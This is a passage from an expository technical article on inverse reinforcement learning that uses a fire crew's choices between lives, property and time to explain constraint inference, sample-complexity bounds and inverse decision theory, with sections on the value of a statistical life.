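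A single lapse reverses this result. Under a hard constraint, forbidden behaviour has a probability of zero, so the learner discards the rule after one call-out in which the crew saves the stock first. A crew that follows its ranking nine times in ten has a 41% chance of at least one lapse in five conflicts and an 88% chance in 20, so more data makes the learner less likely to find the crew's top priority. Allowing occasional violations would solve this, but the constraint would then behave much like a large weight.

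The method also depends heavily on the reward it starts with. If that reward includes property but not crew time, the learner may infer a rule against staying late from the crew leaving some embers burning. Because the method only separates constraints from everything else, it can't rank two constraints that conflict.

The learner can also make the opposite mistake and forbid too much, since an action may be missing from a log only because the occasion for it never arose. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version that penalizes the number of constraints. A larger penalty prevents more spurious rules, but it can also exclude a genuine rule that the data support only weakly, which is likely when conflicts are rare.

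The learned constraint may also differ from the one the person had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) gives the example of an expert who avoids a tree. The learner identifies the larger set of states from which hitting the tree is unavoidable, rather than the tree itself. For a fire crew, it might infer "never let the fire reach the stairs while someone is upstairs" instead of "never let anyone die". The inferred rule depends on the crew's equipment, since with longer ladders a fire on the stairs might no longer be fatal.

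Recent work has extended these methods to rules about time and to choosing demonstrations. *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints in temporal logic. Its evaluation used 20 learned constraints from three tasks and 18 new environments, with 1,000 trajectories generated from each learned policy. Those trajectories measure policy performance, not how many demonstrations the learner needed. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that existing approaches may need a large number of demonstrations, and has the learner generate informative demonstrations itself.

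### When the log contains only five conflicts

The four methods ask for different things in advance, and they also fail differently when the log contains no conflicts between two values.

| Method | Needs beforehand | Learns | With no conflicts between lives and property |
|---|---|---|---|
| LORI | Measured features and the number of reward functions | What each priority consists of, the order and the thresholds | Can return an order that reflects its starting values |
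| Inverse norm conflict resolution | Norms as formulas and a model of the environment | A weight for each norm | Can return weights that reflect its starting values |
| Value-system learning | A list of values, expert comparisons and a model of the environment | A score for each value, then its weight | Can still learn the scores, but not which value has the higher weight |
| Constraint inference | The reward and a model of the environment | What the person never does | Can miss the rule, or forbid things that never came up |

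With five conflicts, the result depends largely on luck. Suppose each conflict is between one percentage point of risk to a person and $100,000 of property, and a learner fits a weighted sum by choosing the weights that make the log most probable. The true difference in reward between protecting the person and saving the property is 2.2, with α set to 1.

| Conflicts in which the crew protects the person | Chance of this result | Fitted difference in reward | Hard constraint survives |
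|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | Infinite | Yes |
| 4 | 33% | 1.4 | No |
| 3 | 7% | 0.4 | No |
| 2 or fewer | 1% | Negative, so the ranking is reversed | No |

In the most common result, the crew protects the person all five times, and no finite difference in reward fits best. A larger difference always makes the log more probable, so the program keeps raising it until something else stops it, often a prior. A prior states which differences were plausible before the learner saw any data. With a bell-shaped prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 3, the fitted difference is 2.7, and the learner expects the crew to protect the person 94% of the time. With a standard deviation of 10, the difference is 4.7 and the figure is 99%. The learner ranks lives first with either prior, but with the wider one it expects about a sixth as many lapses after seeing the same five choices.

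## How many demonstrations inverse reinforcement learning needs

With only five conflicts between lives and property in the log, the learner's answer depends heavily on its prior. A longer log would help, and theorists have proved several bounds on how much data a learner needs. An upper bound is a number of observations that is always enough under certain assumptions, and a lower bound is a number below which every method fails on some problems. These bounds are for learning different targets, none of which is a ranking.

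### Matching what the expert achieves

By matching feature totals, Abbeel and Ng aim for a policy that earns almost as much reward as the expert's. They assume k features, each between 0 and 1, and weights whose sizes add up to at most one. Their bound on the number of demonstrations, m, is

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here γ is the discount factor, ε is the most total reward that the learner may lose compared with the expert, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With three features, a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this gives

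m ≥ 6 / (0.1 × 0.1)² × ln(120) = 60,000 × 4.787 ≈ 287,250

With this discount factor, a feature's total over a demonstration can reach 10, so an error of 0.1 is only 1% of the range. Allowing an error of 10% of the range would cut the number of demonstrations needed to about 2,900.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an average of bounded observations is far from its expected value. Once each feature's total is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the chance that its average over m demonstrations is off by more than τ is at most 2e^(−2τ²m). Abbeel and Ng multiply this by k to cover all k features, set τ to ε(1 − γ)/(2√k), which is about 0.003 here, and solve for m to get the bound.

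This number is enough, but Abbeel and Ng didn't show that it is necessary. Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, where totals vary as much as possible from one demonstration to the next, and real totals may vary much less. In their driving experiment, Abbeel and Ng estimated 15 features from a single two-minute demonstration, and the algorithm reproduced each of five driving styles, at least qualitatively. With the settings above, the bound for 15 features is about 1.9 million demonstrations.

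*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) summarises lower bounds that other researchers have proved for copying an expert. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the learner needs on the order of SH²/ε demonstrations in the worst case, for S states and H steps. If the expert chooses with some randomness, the number grows as 1/ε². The 1/ε² in Abbeel and Ng's formula is therefore probably not just a product of their proof, although the constant in front of it may be.

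The driving experiment also shows how far off the weights can be when a learner only matches feature totals. One demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The algorithm gave the middle lane a weight of 0.81, the right lane −0.51 and driving off the road on the right −0.02. Taken literally, these weights mean that the driver would much rather leave the road than use the right lane. The demonstration contained no evidence for that, because the driver never did either. For a more careful driver, the weights came out in the intended order, with collisions worst and the right lane best.

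### Explaining a policy that the learner already knows

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that already knows what the expert does in every state. It has to find any reward function that makes this policy optimal. The learner doesn't know the environment, so it uses its samples to estimate which states follow from which actions. The number of samples that is enough is

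m ≥ 64 / (qβ²) × (((n − 1)γ + 1) / (1 − γ)²)² × ln(4nk/δ)

Here n is the number of states and k is now the number of actions. The reachability q is the smallest probability of getting from the start to any given state in one step. The margin β is the smallest amount by which the expert's action beats any alternative in any state, for a reward whose scores have absolute values that add up to one.

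Komanduru and Honorio summarise this bound as order n² log(nk), which treats q and β as fixed. But n states can't all have a probability above 1/n, so q is at most 1/n, and the bound grows at least as fast as n³.

The margin matters because the learner plans with an estimated environment. Komanduru and Honorio proved that their method still finds a suitable reward if the estimation error is at most half the margin. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the margin quadruples the samples required. If two actions are exactly tied, no finite number of samples is enough, because the slightest error can make it look as if no reward except zero explains the policy. For a fire crew, the closest decision of any kind would set the margin, even one unrelated to how the crew ranks lives and property, such as where to park the engine.

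In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) proved that a learner needs at least on the order of n log n samples, where n is the number of states. They constructed n problems with nearly identical environments, where the reward that solves one problem fails on all the others. To succeed, the learner has to identify which problem it faces, which takes roughly ln n units of information, and each sample supplies at most about 3.4/n. With 100 states, a learner needs more than 47 samples to have even a 50% chance of being right on these problems.

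The two bounds can be very far apart. One of the simulated problems had seven states, seven actions, a discount factor of 0.1 and a margin of about 0.0032. Here, a version of the lower bound that includes the margin gives about 370 samples, while the upper bound gives at least 1.4 billion at 95% confidence. Komanduru and Honorio tested several methods, and all of them succeeded less than half the time when the number of samples was near the lower bound and improved only with many more.

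Neither bound is on the number of observations of people. If the known policy covers what the crew does when lives and property conflict, the learner has the decisive evidence before it takes its first sample. Otherwise, a reward that ranks either lives or property higher can be correct.

### Estimating every compatible reward

A learner can estimate all the compatible rewards instead of choosing one arbitrarily. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) calls these the feasible reward set. For the fire crew, the learner can conclude that lives rank above property if every reward in the set ranks them that way. If the set contains both rankings, the question is still open.

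The error measures how far the estimated set of rewards is from the true set. Each reward in either set has a closest reward in the other, and the error is the largest distance between any of these pairs. The distance between two rewards is the largest difference in any single score, so a mistake in a rare situation counts as much as one in a common situation.

With S states, A actions and H steps, Metelli and colleagues proved that the number of samples must be at least on the order of

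H³SA / ε² × (ln(1/δ) + S)

If the environment follows the same rules at every step, H² replaces H³. The paper also shows that an algorithm that samples every combination of state, action and step equally often needs no more than this, apart from logarithmic factors.

The lower bound and the algorithm's guarantee grow in the same way, but they differ greatly in size. For 100 states, four actions, 12 steps, an error of 0.1, 99% confidence and the same rules at every step, the lower bound is about 250,000 samples and the guarantee is about 50 billion.

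The proof of the lower bound shows why the learner has to sample the environment so much. In one of its constructions, each action in a state leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, except for one action that makes one outcome slightly more likely. The expert avoids that action. To know which rewards could justify the expert's behavior, the learner has to find the different action, which it can do only by trying them all many times.

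Small errors about the environment can reverse a ranking. The following example adapts an abstract one from Metelli and colleagues, in which the reward depends only on the state. When a fire crew enters a burning shop by the front door, it saves the owner and loses the stock 50.1% of the time, and saves the stock and loses the owner 49.9% of the time. If it enters by the back door, each outcome is equally likely. The crew always uses the front door, so if it cares only about the outcome, it must prefer saving the owner. A learner that estimates the front door's chance of saving the owner at 49.9% will conclude that the crew prefers saving the stock. To estimate that chance to within a tenth of a percentage point, the learner would need to see about a million front-door entries.

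If the reward can also depend on the action, the estimated set changes only slightly, because the learner can attribute the choice to a mild preference for front doors. This makes the estimate more stable but less informative about the ranking.

In their main results, Metelli and colleagues again assume that the learner knows the expert's policy. In an appendix, they drop this assumption. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, one query per state and step is enough. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that all earlier theory on sample sizes for IRL relied on a perfectly rational expert.

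If the expert sometimes varies its action, Metelli and colleagues assume that every action it takes is still optimal. The learner then has to find out which actions the expert ever takes. With S states, this takes at least

S × ln(1/δ) / (4 ln(1/(1 − π_min)))

queries in the worst case, where π_min is the lowest probability of any action that the expert takes at all. For 100 states, a π_min of 1% and 95% confidence, that is about 7,500. As π_min approaches zero, the number grows without limit.

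This assumption does not suit a crew that makes mistakes. If the crew protects the person in four conflicts and the property in one, the learner must treat both choices as optimal. It infers that one percentage point of risk is worth exactly $100,000, or $10 million per life, although the lives-first reward from earlier sections implies $15 million. A longer log makes this worse, as it does with hard constraints.

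All these results also assume the learner can ask about any state, so rare conflicts are no obstacle. Metelli and colleagues point out that a learner that can only watch whole trajectories would need a weaker definition of success, because it might almost never see some states. They suggest averaging the error over the states that a policy visits. That target would be achievable, but errors about rare conflicts would count for less.

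Even with a perfect estimate of the set of compatible rewards, a machine still needs a way to choose how to act. Lazzati and Metelli describe methods that pick any compatible reward, guard against the worst one, or take an average. They prefer averaging, but show that giving equal weight to every reward with scores between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others before the learner has seen any data.

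### One reward from one long record

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues study the noisy choice model in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They assume the learner knows the discount factor and how consistent the expert is. Potential shaping leaves many rewards that fit the expert's behaviour, so they select the one with the smallest average squared score, weighting each state-action pair by how often it occurs in that behaviour. This reward is unique, but it may not be the expert's actual reward.

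If each fire call-out is a single decision that doesn't affect the next, and α = 1, the selected reward scores protecting the person at 0.22 and saving the property at −1.98 when the two conflict. The gap is 2.2, as in the lives-first reward, so the selected reward ranks the two choices correctly. The separate scores mean little, because the method sets them so that their weighted average in each situation is zero.

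The learner estimates the policy from one continuous record of N steps, then calculates the reward from that policy. If the policy belongs to a family with a fixed number of parameters, the squared error falls roughly as 1/N. The bound divides N by the mixing time, which is the number of steps it takes for the starting state to have almost no effect on the current one. If fires depended so much on the season that the mixing time were 250 call-outs, a log of 1,000 call-outs would count as only about four independent observations.

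The bound also weakens if some actions are very unlikely. The reward depends on the logarithm of each action's probability, and it is hard to tell from a crew's records whether it makes a particular mistake once in 10,000 call-outs or once in 100,000.

Without a fixed number of parameters, learning can be much slower. Suppose that d continuous quantities describe the state and that scores vary smoothly with them. If b measures the smoothness, the squared error falls as

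N^(−2b/(2b + d))

apart from logarithmic factors. Belomestny and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this exponent in general. With b = 2, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 32 times as much data if d is 2, and about 3,200 times as much if d is 10. With a fixed number of parameters it takes only about ten times as much, so a great deal depends on whether a short list of features can describe what people value.

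Their error measure, like their choice of reward, weights situations by how often they occur. Suppose a learner has the crew's odds exactly backwards in conflicts between lives and property but is right about everything else. Each score in those conflicts is off by 2.2, a squared error of 4.8. Because the conflicts make up only 0.5% of the log, the learner's average squared error is 0.024.

### Faster learning when the features are known

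In their 2026 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour again assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, but now the expert's choices are noisy and the environment is known. Their method chooses the weights that make the expert's behaviour look least suboptimal. They proved that the squared error in the weights falls as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for IRL, including their own from 2023, measured how much more suboptimal the expert looks under the learned reward than under the best available one, and that error fell only as 1/√n. Halving the squared error in the weights therefore takes twice as many demonstrations, while halving the error in the earlier guarantees takes four times as many.

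The improvement comes from the function that the method minimises, which is curved like the bottom of a bowl near the best weights. A small error in the weights therefore increases the function by only about the square of that error. The averages in the data and the weights are both off by about 1/√n, so the squared error is about 1/n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that no method can beat this rate, even when the true weights are known beforehand to lie in a tiny region.

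The squared error here is the weighted one from the first section. If x is the list of errors in the weights, it equals

xᵀHx

where the matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. If changing the weights in some direction doesn't affect behaviour, H gives that direction no weight at all.

For single-decision call-outs with α = 1, this measure is the average of p(1 − p)D² over all call-outs, where p is the probability of one of the two choices and D is the error in the learner's estimate of how much better one option is than the other. The measure is the same quantity as the Fisher information in an earlier section. The table applies it to a learner that has settled on the property-first reward when the lives-first reward is true, so each of its weights is wrong by 1.6.

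| Type of call-out | Share of log | p(1 − p) | D² | Contribution to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 97% | 0.000017 | 0 | 0 |
| Property against time | 2.5% | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Lives against property | 0.5% | 0.09 | 10.24 | 0.0046 |

The ordinary squared error is 7.7, but the weighted error is 0.0046. If the log contained no conflicts between lives and property, the weighted error would be zero, and the learner would still have the wrong ranking.

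Even so, the faster rate greatly reduces the number of call-outs needed by a learner that does see conflicts. Lives and property tie when the weighted error from this kind of shift reaches about 0.0022. In large samples, the expected error of a maximum-likelihood estimate with three weights is about 3/n, which falls to 0.0022 after about 1,400 call-outs. If the error were 3/√n instead, reaching 0.0022 would take about 1.9 million call-outs. The earlier margin-of-error calculation gave 1,840, which is close to the 1,400 found here.

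It is only a rough guide, however, because the theorem applies only once n passes a threshold, which is higher when the bowl is flatter in its flattest direction. In the fire log, moving in that direction raises or lowers all three weights together, which barely changes behaviour and doesn't affect the ranking. The curvature there is only about 0.00002, so the threshold is probably in the hundreds of thousands of call-outs or higher, depending on a constant the theorem doesn't specify. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give a version without a threshold, but its error bound is larger.

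Chance can also slow learning, because their method compares the totals in the log with the totals its model of the environment predicts. If a log happens to contain more conflicts than usual, the method may attribute part of the difference to the crew's priorities. A maximum-likelihood fit to the choices themselves avoids this but can be much harder to compute when outcomes are uncertain.

### A good average and a wrong priority

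The table compares the bounds. "Enough" refers to an upper bound and "needed" to a lower one.

| Source | Target | Bound | Consequence for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | A policy that earns nearly as much as the expert's | Enough: 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ) demonstrations | A policy that reverses a rare priority can qualify |
| *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* | A policy that earns nearly as much as the expert's | Needed: order SH²/ε if the expert never varies, 1/ε² if it does | The same |
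| Komanduru and Honorio | Any reward that explains a known policy | Enough: order n² log(nk) samples; needed: order n log n | Either ranking qualifies if the policy doesn't cover the conflict |
| Metelli and colleagues | Every reward that explains the policy | Needed, and nearly enough: order H³SA/ε² × (ln(1/δ) + S) samples | Shows whether the ranking is settled, but treats lapses as ties |
| Belomestny and colleagues | One selected reward | Squared error falls as 1/N, or as N^(−2b/(2b + d)) | Errors about rare conflicts count for little |
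| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | The weights on known features | Squared error falls as 1/n | Errors about rare conflicts count for little, and errors about absent ones for nothing |

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, like the one for strict rankings, can hold even if the learner has a priority wrong. In this example, each call-out is a single decision, so γ is zero, and the three features record whether the crew lowered the risk to a person, saved the property and saved an hour. With 287,250 call-outs, the formula guarantees at 95% confidence that the learner's feature averages are within a distance of 0.01 of the crew's.

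Suppose a policy always saves the property when it conflicts with a life, but copies the crew in all other call-outs. These conflicts are 0.5% of call-outs, and the crew protects the person in 90% of them, so the policy's average is 0.0045 below the crew's for lives and 0.0045 above it for property. The combined distance is √(0.0045² + 0.0045²), or 0.0064, so the policy meets the guarantee. If the crew's true weights on lives, property and time are a half, a third and a sixth, the policy also earns 99.9% of the crew's average reward.

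The log in this example would contain about 1,400 conflicts between lives and property, far more than a learner needs to find out which comes first, but the guarantee doesn't require the learner to use them. Excluding the policy would require an ε below 0.0064, which by the formula would take about 710,000 call-outs.

That number is large mostly because the formula averages over call-outs in which the two values don't conflict. In the conflicts alone, the policy's distance from the crew is 1.27 instead of 0.0064. The same formula applied to only the conflicts requires 18 of them, which would take about 3,600 call-outs to collect.

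## Rare high-stakes choices and everyday risk-taking

A learner needs thousands of call-outs to collect 18 conflicts, but a single dramatic conflict might be more informative. Suppose the crew lets a $2 million warehouse burn while it gets one person out. If the crew knew the person would otherwise have died, then it values a life at more than $2 million.

This doesn't exclude a crew with the property-first reward from earlier sections. That reward values a life at about $8.3 million, so the crew would let the warehouse burn too. With α = 1, the rescue is better by 572 under the lives-first reward and by 380 under the property-first one. Both rewards make the rescue practically certain, so observing it doesn't change the learner's odds between them.

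### What one choice bounds

If a crew gives up property to lower someone's risk of death, it values a life at more than the property's value divided by the reduction in risk, and at less than that if it keeps the property. Barring mistakes, each choice therefore gives either a lower or an upper bound on the value the crew places on a life, but not both.

| What the crew does | Value of a life to the crew |
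|---|---|
| Gives up a $2 million warehouse to save someone who would otherwise die | More than $2 million |
| Gives up $100,000 of stock to cut a risk of death by one percentage point | More than $10 million |
| Refuses to give up $200,000 of stock to cut a risk by one point | Less than $20 million |

Losing $100,000 of stock would not make the news, but giving it up to avoid a one-percentage-point risk of death implies that a life is worth at least $10 million, five times the minimum implied by the burning warehouse. Adding the refusal narrows the value of a life to between $10 million and $20 million.

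A single refusal to make a sacrifice to save lives is evidence against a strict ordering, but no sacrifice can establish one, because a high enough value per life would explain it equally well.

A change in American speed limits provides a real example of a one-sided limit on the value of a life. In 1987 the federal government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate roads from 55 to 65 miles per hour. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, reasoned that the states that did so must have valued the time saved more than the lives lost. In the 21 of these states with complete data, speeds rose by about 3.5% and fatality rates by about 35%, which meant 125,000 hours saved per additional death. At the average hourly wage, those hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, so these states valued a life at no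 more than that amount.

The true figure could be far lower. To estimate it, Ashenfelter and Greenstone modeled which states raised their speed limits and which did not. The estimates were mostly below $1.54 million but very imprecise. The upper bound itself depends on legislators having foreseen the rise in deaths, and it seems doubtful that they foresaw a rise of 35%.

### Close calls and lopsided ones

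When a crew's choices are noisy, the limits become gradual. The table below shows how often three crews would protect a person if that cut the risk of death by one percentage point. The crews put the same weight on property, 4.4 per $100,000, and differ only in how much they value a life.

| Property lost by protecting the person | Crew that values a life at $10 million | $15 million | $20 million |
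|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 97% | 99.7% | 99.96% |
| $150,000 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| $300,000 | 0.015% | 0.14% | 1.2% |

A few choices at $150,000 would distinguish these crews. At $20,000 or $300,000 they behave almost identically, so the learner would need hundreds of choices to tell the $15 million crew from the $20 million one. The formula for Fisher information implies that the most useful choices are near the point where the crew is indifferent, but finding that point requires observing some choices first.

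However, choices between options of similar value may be noisier than the formula assumes. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) covers more than 66,000 decisions between options that differed on several attributes or paid out at different times.

People chose inconsistently about 5% of the time when one option was better in nearly every respect, and more than four times as often when the trade-offs were largest. The pattern held after controlling for the difference in value between the options. In choices between lotteries, the rate of inconsistency ranged from 16% to nearly 30%.

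This matters most when two large stakes are nearly equal. Suppose the crew can save either a person who will otherwise die or a factory worth $14.9 million. Under the lives-first reward, the person is worth 660 and the factory 655.6, a gap of 4.4, so the noisy choice model predicts that the crew saves the person 99% of the time. People are unlikely to weigh a life against a factory that precisely, so a learner with a fixed α would infer far too much from the crew's choice.

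### Why emergencies make awkward evidence

Emergencies that force a choice between lives and property are rare, as the earlier waiting-time calculations showed. With only a handful of cases, anything unusual about one of them can change how the learner ranks lives against property.

Time pressure makes each case less informative. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of a doctor in a hectic emergency room who decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack using only a few pieces of data, such as blood pressure and heart rate. Suppose that haste makes a fire crew follow its ranking in 75% of conflicts instead of 90%. Each time the crew protects the person, the odds that it ranks the person first, rather than the reverse, should then be multiplied by 3, not 9. Starting from even odds, three such rescues should bring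 them to 27 to 1, but a learner that assumes the usual 90% will put them at 729 to 1.

The crew may also be wrong about the odds. Suppose it gives up $200,000 of stock to search a building, believing that the search cuts someone's risk of death by 20 percentage points, when the true figure is one point. Given the crew's beliefs, the choice implies that it values a life at more than $1 million. A learner that uses the true figure will infer a value above $20 million. To avoid this error, the log would have to record what the crew believed at the time, and an incident report written the next morning is an unreliable record of those beliefs.

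People who deal with emergencies are unusual too, because most of them chose that work. *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life* (Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues, 2021) estimated how much money US soldiers required to accept a higher risk of death. At the same level of risk, men in combat jobs required less than a seventh as much as men in other army jobs. Such differences are a problem if a learner has to generalise from fire crews to the people whose buildings they enter, but not if it only has to learn the priorities of one crew.

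### Whether a few critical demonstrations are enough

The machine learning paper *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) defines a critical state as one in which acting at random turns out much worse than acting optimally. In the video game Pong, a state becomes critical when the paddle no longer has plenty of time to reach the ball. The definition was meant to help people judge when to trust a machine's policy, not to infer anyone's values.

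Critical states seem to be a minority. *CARL* (2025) took an AI agent that answers questions by searching the web and resampled its action in 294 states from 70 tasks to see whether the result changed. In more than half of the states, resampling made almost no difference. The aim was to train agents more efficiently by concentrating on the states that matter.

But a state can be critical without revealing anything about priorities. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, use a version of the definition that scores a state by how much the value of its best action exceeds the average for all available actions, and calls the state critical if the score is above a chosen threshold. With two actions, the score is half the gap between their values. Under the lives-first reward, a routine call-out scores 5.5 and a conflict between one point of risk and $100,000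 scores 1.1. Any threshold low enough to include the conflicts would also include all 970 routine call-outs. The even choice at $150,000, which is the most useful for finding the exchange rate, scores zero.

Brown and colleagues found a similar weakness in practice. In simple grid worlds, they compared several ways of choosing questions for a short test of whether a robot shares a person's reward function. Tests built from critical states needed significantly more questions than the others, and many of those questions were redundant because different states are often important for the same reason. These tests also worked well only with a carefully tuned threshold.

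Choosing questions by what the answers reveal about the reward worked better. One grid world was an island where the robot scored 50 for reaching its goal, −1 for each step on land and −50 for each step in water. Two comparisons between routes were enough to verify any rational robot that used the same features. One checked that the robot preferred reaching the goal to walking further, and the other that it preferred walking on land to entering the water. In a driving simulator with a simulated person, one test achieved perfect accuracy with six questions, selected from 100 preferences the researchers had already collected. A pilot study with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate.

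These tests are short partly because whoever writes them already knows the right answers or has worked them out from a larger set of preferences. Similarly, finding the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches a reward requires a teacher who already knows the reward. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) treats this search as a covering problem. Each demonstration rules out some rewards, and the teacher looks for the fewest demonstrations that together rule out every reward that the expert's full policy would. A learner reading a log can't select demonstrations this way because it doesn't yet know the reward.

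Some recent experiments suggest that the right demonstrations can replace many ordinary ones. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), a simulated robot arm had to pick up and place objects, but the demonstrations were only gestures towards the goal, without picking up or placing anything. The learner had trained on behaviour labelled with rewards. Over 30 trials, the rewards it inferred led to a score of 0.822 for getting close to the goal, compared with 0.903 for the true reward. Methods that imitated the gestures scored zero or less.

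The method recovered accurate rewards even from clumsy demonstrations, as long as they identified the goal. It still needed a lot of labelled data for difficult rewards, and it tended to fail when the labels did not cover every situation a robot might get into. Such labels probably miss rare conflicts between values.

People also provide high-stakes evidence when they step in to stop a machine's mistake. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, treat each intervention as a preference for the person's action over the machine's, and apply that preference to several predicted future steps as well as the current one. In driving and robotic manipulation, this reduced the number of demonstrations needed. However, the method learns a policy, not a ranking of priorities, and an intervention that prevents a crash reveals little about how a driver ranks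 safety, comfort and punctuality, since a crash is bad for all three.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) comes closest to the fire crew's problem. People first give demonstrations without guidance, and may pay little attention to some features. They then give a few more after being directed to the features the first set left unclear. The method fits the same reward weights to both sets but lets the person's reliability on each feature differ between them, whereas simply pooling the sets would treat them as equally reliable. A learner could do the same with rushed and unhurried call-outs, which would keep it from misreading odds of 27 to 1 as 729 to 1.

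### Searching a building that may be empty

Fire crews rarely know that someone will die unless they act. Much more often, they face a locked building that is probably empty. How they respond reveals how they weigh lives, even if nobody is inside.

Suppose that searching a warehouse costs $150,000 of stock. If someone is inside, the search saves them, and without it they die.

| | Someone inside | Nobody inside |
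|---|---|---|
| Search | $150,000 of stock lost | $150,000 of stock lost |
| Don't search | One death | Nothing lost |

A crew that values a life at $15 million should search if the chance that someone is inside is at least 1%, because 1% of $15 million is $150,000. A crew that values a life at $10 million should search only if the chance is at least 1.5%. The lowest chance at which a crew will search therefore shows its exchange rate between money and lives.

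Laidlaw and Russell analysed this kind of inference, called inverse decision theory. The decision maker sees some evidence and chooses whether to act. One choice is correct, but the evidence may not settle which. They showed that any table of costs like the one above is equivalent to one with a single unknown, c. Wrongly acting costs c, wrongly not acting costs 1 − c, and correct decisions cost nothing.

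Let q be the probability, given the evidence, that acting is correct. The expected cost of acting is c(1 − q), and the expected cost of not acting is (1 − c)q. Acting is at least as good when

c(1 − q) ≤ (1 − c)q, which simplifies to q ≥ c

For the $15 million crew, c is 1%.

If the crew always knew whether someone was inside, q would be either 0 or 1. Any crew that valued a life at more than $150,000 would search the occupied buildings and leave the empty ones, so its log would give only a lower limit on that value, as the $2 million warehouse did. In Laidlaw and Russell's quarantine example, nobody would quarantine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test was negative, but people would disagree about a traveller with some symptoms and no test. Their decisions about the untested traveller show how they weigh public health against freedom of movement.

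Their main theorem gives the number of decisions that is enough to find c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

The parameter p_c measures how often the decision maker faces cases close to the threshold c. The probability that q falls within ε above c must be at least p_c ε, and the same bound applies to the probability that q falls within ε below c.

If the learner sees at least one decision within ε on each side of the threshold, any value of c that fits the data must be within ε of the truth. The formula is therefore the same as Lazzati and Metelli's for seeing every rare state, with two states that each appear with probability p_c ε.

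Suppose the learner must establish with 95% confidence that the crew's threshold is between 0.8% and 1.2%, equivalent to a value per life between $12.5 million and $18.75 million. The number of decisions it must observe depends on how the chance that someone is inside varies between warehouses.

| Chance that someone is inside | p_c | Decisions that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0% to 10% | 10 | 185 |
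| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 1 | 1,845 |
| Always 0% or 100% | 0 | No number is enough |

Laidlaw and Russell also proved that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor. With a p_c of 10 and the same accuracy and confidence, 14 decisions are too few for some problems. Without any uncertainty, every method has at least a 50% chance of a large error for some value of c, however many decisions it uses.

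Doubling the accuracy only doubles the number of decisions needed, whereas for most of the earlier estimates it would quadruple it. This is because the theorem assumes a perfectly consistent crew, whose decisions change abruptly at the threshold, while a noisy crew's decisions change gradually. Learning from a noisy crew need not take many more decisions, however. With the lives-first weights and α = 1, Fisher information suggests that about 135 decisions would be enough in the first case in the table, if the learner already knows α and the weight on property. That is fewer than the theorem's 185 because the theorem covers even the worst estimate that fits the data.

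Ignored evidence is a more serious problem. Suppose the chance that someone is in a warehouse at night is 0.5% on average, but 5% if a car is parked outside. A commander who never looks at the car park decides not to search a warehouse with a car outside. A learner that assumes the commander took the car into account will infer that the crew values a life at less than $3 million, when the decision only shows that the crew values it at less than $30 million.

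Laidlaw and Russell proved that the same formula holds if the learner knows which evidence the decision maker uses. If it doesn't know, it may have to infer this too, and the number of decisions it must observe then grows with 1/ε² and with the variety of rules the decision maker might be following. Guaranteeing that c is identifiable in this case requires a further technical condition.

As Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge, the theory also assumes that the learner knows the true probabilities and that the decision maker minimises expected cost, which people often don't do.

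A crew with the kind of threshold Hüyük and colleagues describe does not weigh its values against each other. Suppose it ignores any risk to life below one percentage point and gives absolute priority to any risk above that. With $150,000 of stock at stake, it searches at 1%, as the $15 million crew does. With $1.5 million at stake, the crew that weighs its values waits until the chance is 10%, while the other still searches at 1%. Everyday decisions can distinguish these crews, but only if the value of the stock varies.

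### What workers accept for a riskier job

Economists have studied everyday risks on a much larger scale, mostly through wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,200 more a year. Among 10,000 people in the riskier job, we would expect one extra death a year, and together they would earn an extra $12 million. Economists call this $12 million the value of a statistical life, "statistical" because nobody knows in advance who will die. It is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk, and doesn't imply that anyone would accept $12 million in exchange for certain death.

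Real jobs differ in many ways, so economists estimate the effect of risk while holding other things constant. Viscusi (2018), in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, gives the standard equation:

wage = β₀ + β₁ × fatality rate + the effects of other characteristics + error

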